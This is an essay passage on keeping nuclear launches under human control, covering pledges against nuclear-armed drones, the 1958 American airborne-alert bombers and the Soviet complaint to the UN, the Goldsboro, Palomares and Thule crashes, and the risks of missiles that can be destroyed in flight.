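Britain promised in the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times". This promise can only cover the decision to launch, because Britain's nuclear weapons are submarine-launched ballistic missiles, which nobody can control in flight. A 2022 joint statement by Britain, France and the United States also concerned human control of launches.

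In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not address what happens after that decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is non-binding and concerns command systems more than delivery vehicles.

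A new administration can replace a posture review, so Depp and Scharre would prefer a law. They cite a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defenses. A House bill of April 2023 would have barred funding for any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The annual defense law of December 2024 included a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision, though it doesn't require those people to be aboard.

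Depp and Scharre want the United States to promise not to put nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms, such as drone bombers. They argue that a president who launches a missile has decided to attack, but a president could send a drone on patrol without having decided to attack.

| Promise or proposal | What it covers | Would it rule out a nuclear drone flown by remote control? |
|---|---|---|
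| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Probably not |
| British policy, 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defense law, 2024 | Nuclear safeguards and human action in carrying out orders | Probably not |
| Hruby and Miller's proposed ban, 2021 | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | No |
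| Depp and Scharre's proposed pledge, 2024 | Recoverable uncrewed platforms | Yes |

The proposed pledge would not cover single-use weapons such as cruise missiles and torpedoes. Depp and Scharre use Poseidon as an example of the danger because it could in principle go on patrol. But if Poseidon is a single-use weapon, as Sutton believes, Russia could sign the pledge and deploy Poseidon without violating it.

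The United States would give up little by making the pledge, since its generals want crews anyway. Scharre acknowledged in Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers* that the matter may look different to countries such as North Korea, Pakistan and India, whose forces are more vulnerable than America's. Many nuclear-armed countries can't build a long-range bomber that would get through modern air defenses, and for some of them a drone may be the only aircraft that could reach a distant target.

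## Whether being able to call weapons back makes leaders launch sooner

Leaders who believe they can undo a launch need less evidence before ordering one. They may therefore launch more often, and some of those launches may go wrong. People similarly argue that seat belts may tempt some drivers to go faster.

In March 1958, for example, the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff ordered alert bombers to take off automatically, and justified this by saying that a false alarm would carry no risk. The fail-safe procedure thus allowed the bombers to launch on weaker evidence and without approval from Washington.

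The Strategic Air Command (SAC) was sometimes more cautious than this order suggests. During the radar blackout of November 1961, its B-52 crews started their engines but stayed on the ground.

The chief of staff's claim left out two dangers. A bomber could crash with its weapons aboard, and the Soviets might see the bombers coming without knowing that they would turn back.

### What the Soviets would see

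The National Security Council discussed how the Soviets might react in late May 1958. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected no reaction, because they thought the Soviets would not recognize the launch for what it was. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said the flights would avoid triggering the Soviet early-warning system. He admitted that each side would learn something about the other's flights before those flights reached its radars, and that this involved "a certain risk". President Eisenhower agreed that the flights could continue. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, saw no need for an intelligence estimate of how the Soviets would react.

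The Joint Chiefs' answer is hard to reconcile with an earlier use of the same bombers. Time reported that during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Moscow threatened to intervene, the United States put alert crews into the air so that the Soviets would see them on radar.

If the Soviets did notice a launch, their response could make a false alarm look real. Suppose American radar operators mistake a flock of geese for Soviet bombers and SAC launches its alert force. The Soviets detect the launch and send up their own bombers as a precaution. American radars now detect real Soviet bombers, which seem to confirm the original alarm. Both forces may have orders to turn back, but neither government can see the other's orders, and each has a reason to let its own bombers fly on until the other side's bombers turn back.

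At the same meeting, the Joint Chiefs answered Eisenhower's question from April about whether bombers could give him more time by circling at their turning points for a while instead of going straight home. They liked the idea, but the war plan already used almost all of each aircraft's range, so only a small percentage of the force had enough fuel to wait.

### The complaint to the Security Council

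The Soviet Union had already reacted on 18 April 1958, when it asked the UN Security Council for "urgent measures" to end flights by American aircraft with atomic and hydrogen bombs toward its frontiers. Time magazine traced the complaint to a news agency's account of an imaginary Strategic Air Command flight. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* describes Eisenhower's "real distress" that press releases apparently approved by the Defense Department had led to the protest. Christian Herter, a senior State Department official, found that the fail-safe idea had been public since November 1957.

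The Soviets could therefore have read that the bombers were supposed to turn back, but they had no way to check that any particular bomber would.

The Soviet Union withdrew its first draft resolution on 21 April and submitted a longer one for a vote on 2 May. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958), the second draft called on the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft toward other countries' frontiers to threaten them or to stage "military demonstrations". The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, warned of a "spontaneous outbreak of atomic war". Nine members voted against the draft, Sweden abstained, and only the Soviet Union voted for it.

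Earlier in the meeting Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador, had described the Soviet complaint as an obvious attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Lodge fairly described why SAC wanted to launch early, but he did not address the danger of starting a war unintentionally.

Lodge was speaking just after the Soviet Union had vetoed an American proposal for an international inspection zone in the Arctic, which the other ten members supported. Inspectors could have reported that bombers had taken off but not whether they would turn round, so inspection would have met only part of the Soviet complaint, although Lodge thought it would meet it precisely. The proposal was also partly a tactic. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter* had listed among the advantages of an American resolution that it could "dramatize Soviet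 intransigence".

The flights worried some of America's allies too. In Hansard (1958), the record of the British Parliament, one member asked the prime minister to propose suspending such patrols until a planned summit meeting. Another cited a Soviet warning that Britain would be involved immediately in any war.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

American officials were worried about crashes within months of the chief of staff's memorandum. According to Burr, a B-52 caught fire at Loring Air Force Base in Maine in June 1958, and another crashed near the base in early September. John McCone, who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted SAC to confine its first airborne alert test to Loring so that if a crash set off a bomb's conventional explosives, it would contaminate only one base.

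SAC went on to fly armed bombers around the clock, and several crashed. The three best-known accidents killed 11 people between them.

| Accident | What happened to the aircraft | What happened to the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | A B-52 leaked fuel and broke up in the air | Two hydrogen bombs fell. One landed by parachute and the other broke up in a field, where part of it remains |
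| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | A B-52 collided with a tanker while refueling | Explosives in two of four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. One landed largely intact, and the US Navy recovered the last from the sea after 80 days |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | A fire in the cabin forced the crew to bail out, and the B-52 hit the sea ice | The explosives in the four bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice |

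None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. The United States ended the airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. By then it had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, so it depended much less on keeping bombers in the air. The crash also caused a political problem. Burr reports that the United States had never asked Denmark for permission to fly the bombers over Greenland, because it believed existing agreements allowed the flights. Danish officials had gradually realized the aircraft carried nuclear weapons but had not objected.

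The accidents allow a rough estimate of the risk that the chief of staff had dismissed. SAC flew up to 12 missions a day from November 1961, when the alert took its routine form under the name Chrome Dome, until January 1968. With the extra flights of the Cuban missile crisis, that comes to at most about 29,000. Three armed B-52s crashed in that time, at Palomares, at Thule and in Maryland in 1964. (The Goldsboro bomber was on an earlier trial.) That makes at least one crash for every 9,700 missions. If SAC had launched 100 armed bombers on a false alarm, the chance of a crash would have been

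100 / 9,700 ≈ 1 percent.

A hurried mass take-off is probably more dangerous than a routine patrol, so the real figure may have been higher. Still, a 1 percent chance of a crash that probably would not cause a nuclear explosion is worth accepting to avoid a mistaken missile launch. The Soviet reaction was the more important omission.

SAC's better record during the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence that its flights were safer then. It flew 2,088 armed missions in about a month without a serious accident, and President Kennedy gave its commander, General Power, a flight safety award. At one crash per 9,700 missions, SAC already had about an 80 percent chance of getting through that month safely.

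### Patrols without crews

Uncrewed aircraft could do what Eisenhower wanted and wait for days near a turning point. Launching would then become routine, and the important decision would be whether to give the go order.

No crew would die in a crash, which removes a reason for restraint. The bombs would be just as dangerous to people on the ground, and the number of crashes depends on how long the aircraft spend in the air. SAC's missions in the Cuban crisis lasted about 20 hours on average. If its other patrols were about as long, Chrome Dome took at most about 580,000 flying hours, or about 190,000 for each crash. A government that kept 12 drones in the air all year would fly

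12 × 24 × 365 ≈ 105,000 hours,

so at the B-52's rate it could expect a crash about every 22 months. Nobody knows whether nuclear-armed drones would do better or worse. They could take off less often, since each flight would last longer. The cabin fire at Thule started in cushions near a heater, which a drone would not need. But a drone that refueled in the air could have an accident like the one at Palomares, and it would have no crew to deal with a fuel leak or engine trouble.

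The other country might get used to a drone patrol that flew the same route every week, and then misread an ordinary change of route as the start of an attack. It might also be more willing to shoot down an aircraft with nobody aboard. If it did, the owner would have to decide whether the loss of a nuclear-armed drone was an act of war or an accident.

### Twenty more minutes for a missile launch

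A way to destroy ballistic missiles in flight would make the same problem more dangerous, because a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be held in the air while leaders decide. Frankel thought a destruct system could strengthen the threat to launch on warning. A president has so few minutes to decide that an enemy may not believe he would fire, and so may be willing to attack first. With a destruct system, the president could launch some of his land-based missiles and use their remaining flight time, roughly 20 minutes, to find out whether the attack was real.

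Frankel's argument depends on the system making the president more willing to launch, because otherwise the enemy has no new reason to believe the threat. But that willingness will also make him more likely to launch on a false alarm.

The added deterrence is worth less if the enemy already fears a prompt launch. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) suggest that American officials wanted the Soviets to be unsure. Harold Brown, later defense secretary, thought in 1970 that the possibility of launch on warning could make an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive". President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning said that the United States should not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. If uncertainty already deterred the Soviets, Frankel's system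 would have added little deterrence while still making mistaken launches more likely.

Critics worried more about the mistakes. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis because of the risk of a false alarm. A destruct system would partly meet that objection. It would do less to meet the objection of William Odom, a White House aide, who thought in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to show whether American missiles were under attack. Another 20 minutes would help only if better information arrived in that time. Odom also objected that the launch option in the war plan would hit "empty Soviet silos", and an abort system would not change that.

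### How many extra launches are too many

An abort system might make leaders launch by mistake more often, but each mistaken launch would be less likely to end in a nuclear explosion. The table assumes, for illustration, that there would be 10 mistaken launches in 1,000 years without the system, and that the system would abort 80 percent of mistaken launches.

| Case | Mistaken launches | Stopped | Reach their targets |
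|---|---|---|---|
| No abort system | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Abort system, twice as many launches | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Abort system, five times as many | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Abort system, eight times as many | 80 | 64 | 16 |

In general, if the system stops a share *s* of mistaken launches, total harm falls only while launches rise by less than a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

The factor is 5 at *s* = 0.8 and 2 at *s* = 0.5. If the system can't stop any weapons in time, which might be true of submarine missiles with a 15-minute flight, the factor is 1 and any increase in launches does harm.

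A fivefold increase sounds like a lot, so the formula seems to favor abort systems. But it treats a stopped launch as harmless. The other country may have seen the missiles and fired back before they blew up. If a stopped launch still leads to a war in a share *r* of cases, and that war is as bad as a mistaken strike that nobody stopped, the factor becomes

1 / (1 − *s* + *rs*).

If *r* is 0.1, the factor falls from 5 to about 3.6 when *s* is 0.8, and from 100 to about 9 when *s* is 0.99. Even a perfect abort system could not raise the factor above 10. Once the abort system works fairly well, convincing the other side matters more than making the system slightly more reliable.

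The same formula applies to bombers. A recalled bomber is much less likely than a missile to provoke retaliation, because it is still hours from its target and radar can show it turning away. A much larger increase in launches is therefore tolerable with bombers than with missiles.

The extra launches may also be easier to stop than the others. A president who fires only because he can abort is already unsure about the warning, so he will probably look for evidence against it and may be easier to persuade than one who would have fired anyway. This would raise *s*, though nobody can say by how much. There is no record of how leaders behave with missiles they can abort, so any estimate of the number of extra launches is a guess.

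### Commitment and signals

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up the ability to back down. If an army burns the bridge behind it, its opponent knows that it will have to fight. By this logic, a missile that nobody can stop after launch is a better deterrent than one its owner can still destroy.

Schelling's point applies best to retaliation against a real attack. It gives no reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If the warning is false, a government that has bound itself to retaliate is committed to attacking a country that has done nothing.

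A government can use recallable aircraft to show resolve before it has decided to fight. Power thought that an airborne alert would strengthen American diplomacy in peacetime, and that SAC could expand a small one in a crisis. SAC did so in October 1962, raising daily missions from 12 to 66 and later to 75. French leaders have made a similar case for their nuclear aircraft. At the Istres air base in February 2015, President François Hollande said they make France's determination visible in a major crisis and so help to avoid a slide toward extreme measures.

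The signal is safer than a missile launch but easier to ignore, because the other side knows that the bombers can be called back. It can also be alarming. Burr notes that Power's airborne alert was consistent with striking first, since the bombers would already be closer to their targets. The Soviets could not know whether a larger patrol meant diplomacy or preparation for an attack.

Frankel considered whether a president might use abortable missiles to "play chicken" by launching a few, demanding concessions and planning to destroy the missiles in flight if he didn't get them. Frankel thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unlikely. But that history is weaker evidence than it seems, because no president in those years had missiles he could abort, and presidents did use recallable bombers to send signals.

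Schelling's logic gives a better reason to doubt it. A driver who can still swerve is less frightening than one who has thrown away the steering wheel, so an opponent who knew about the destruct system might simply wait for the president to use it. He might also fire back at once. Even if he waited, the bluff would be extremely dangerous. If a president launched ten missiles and each had a 99 percent chance of obeying the destruct signal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fly on to its target would be

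1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent.
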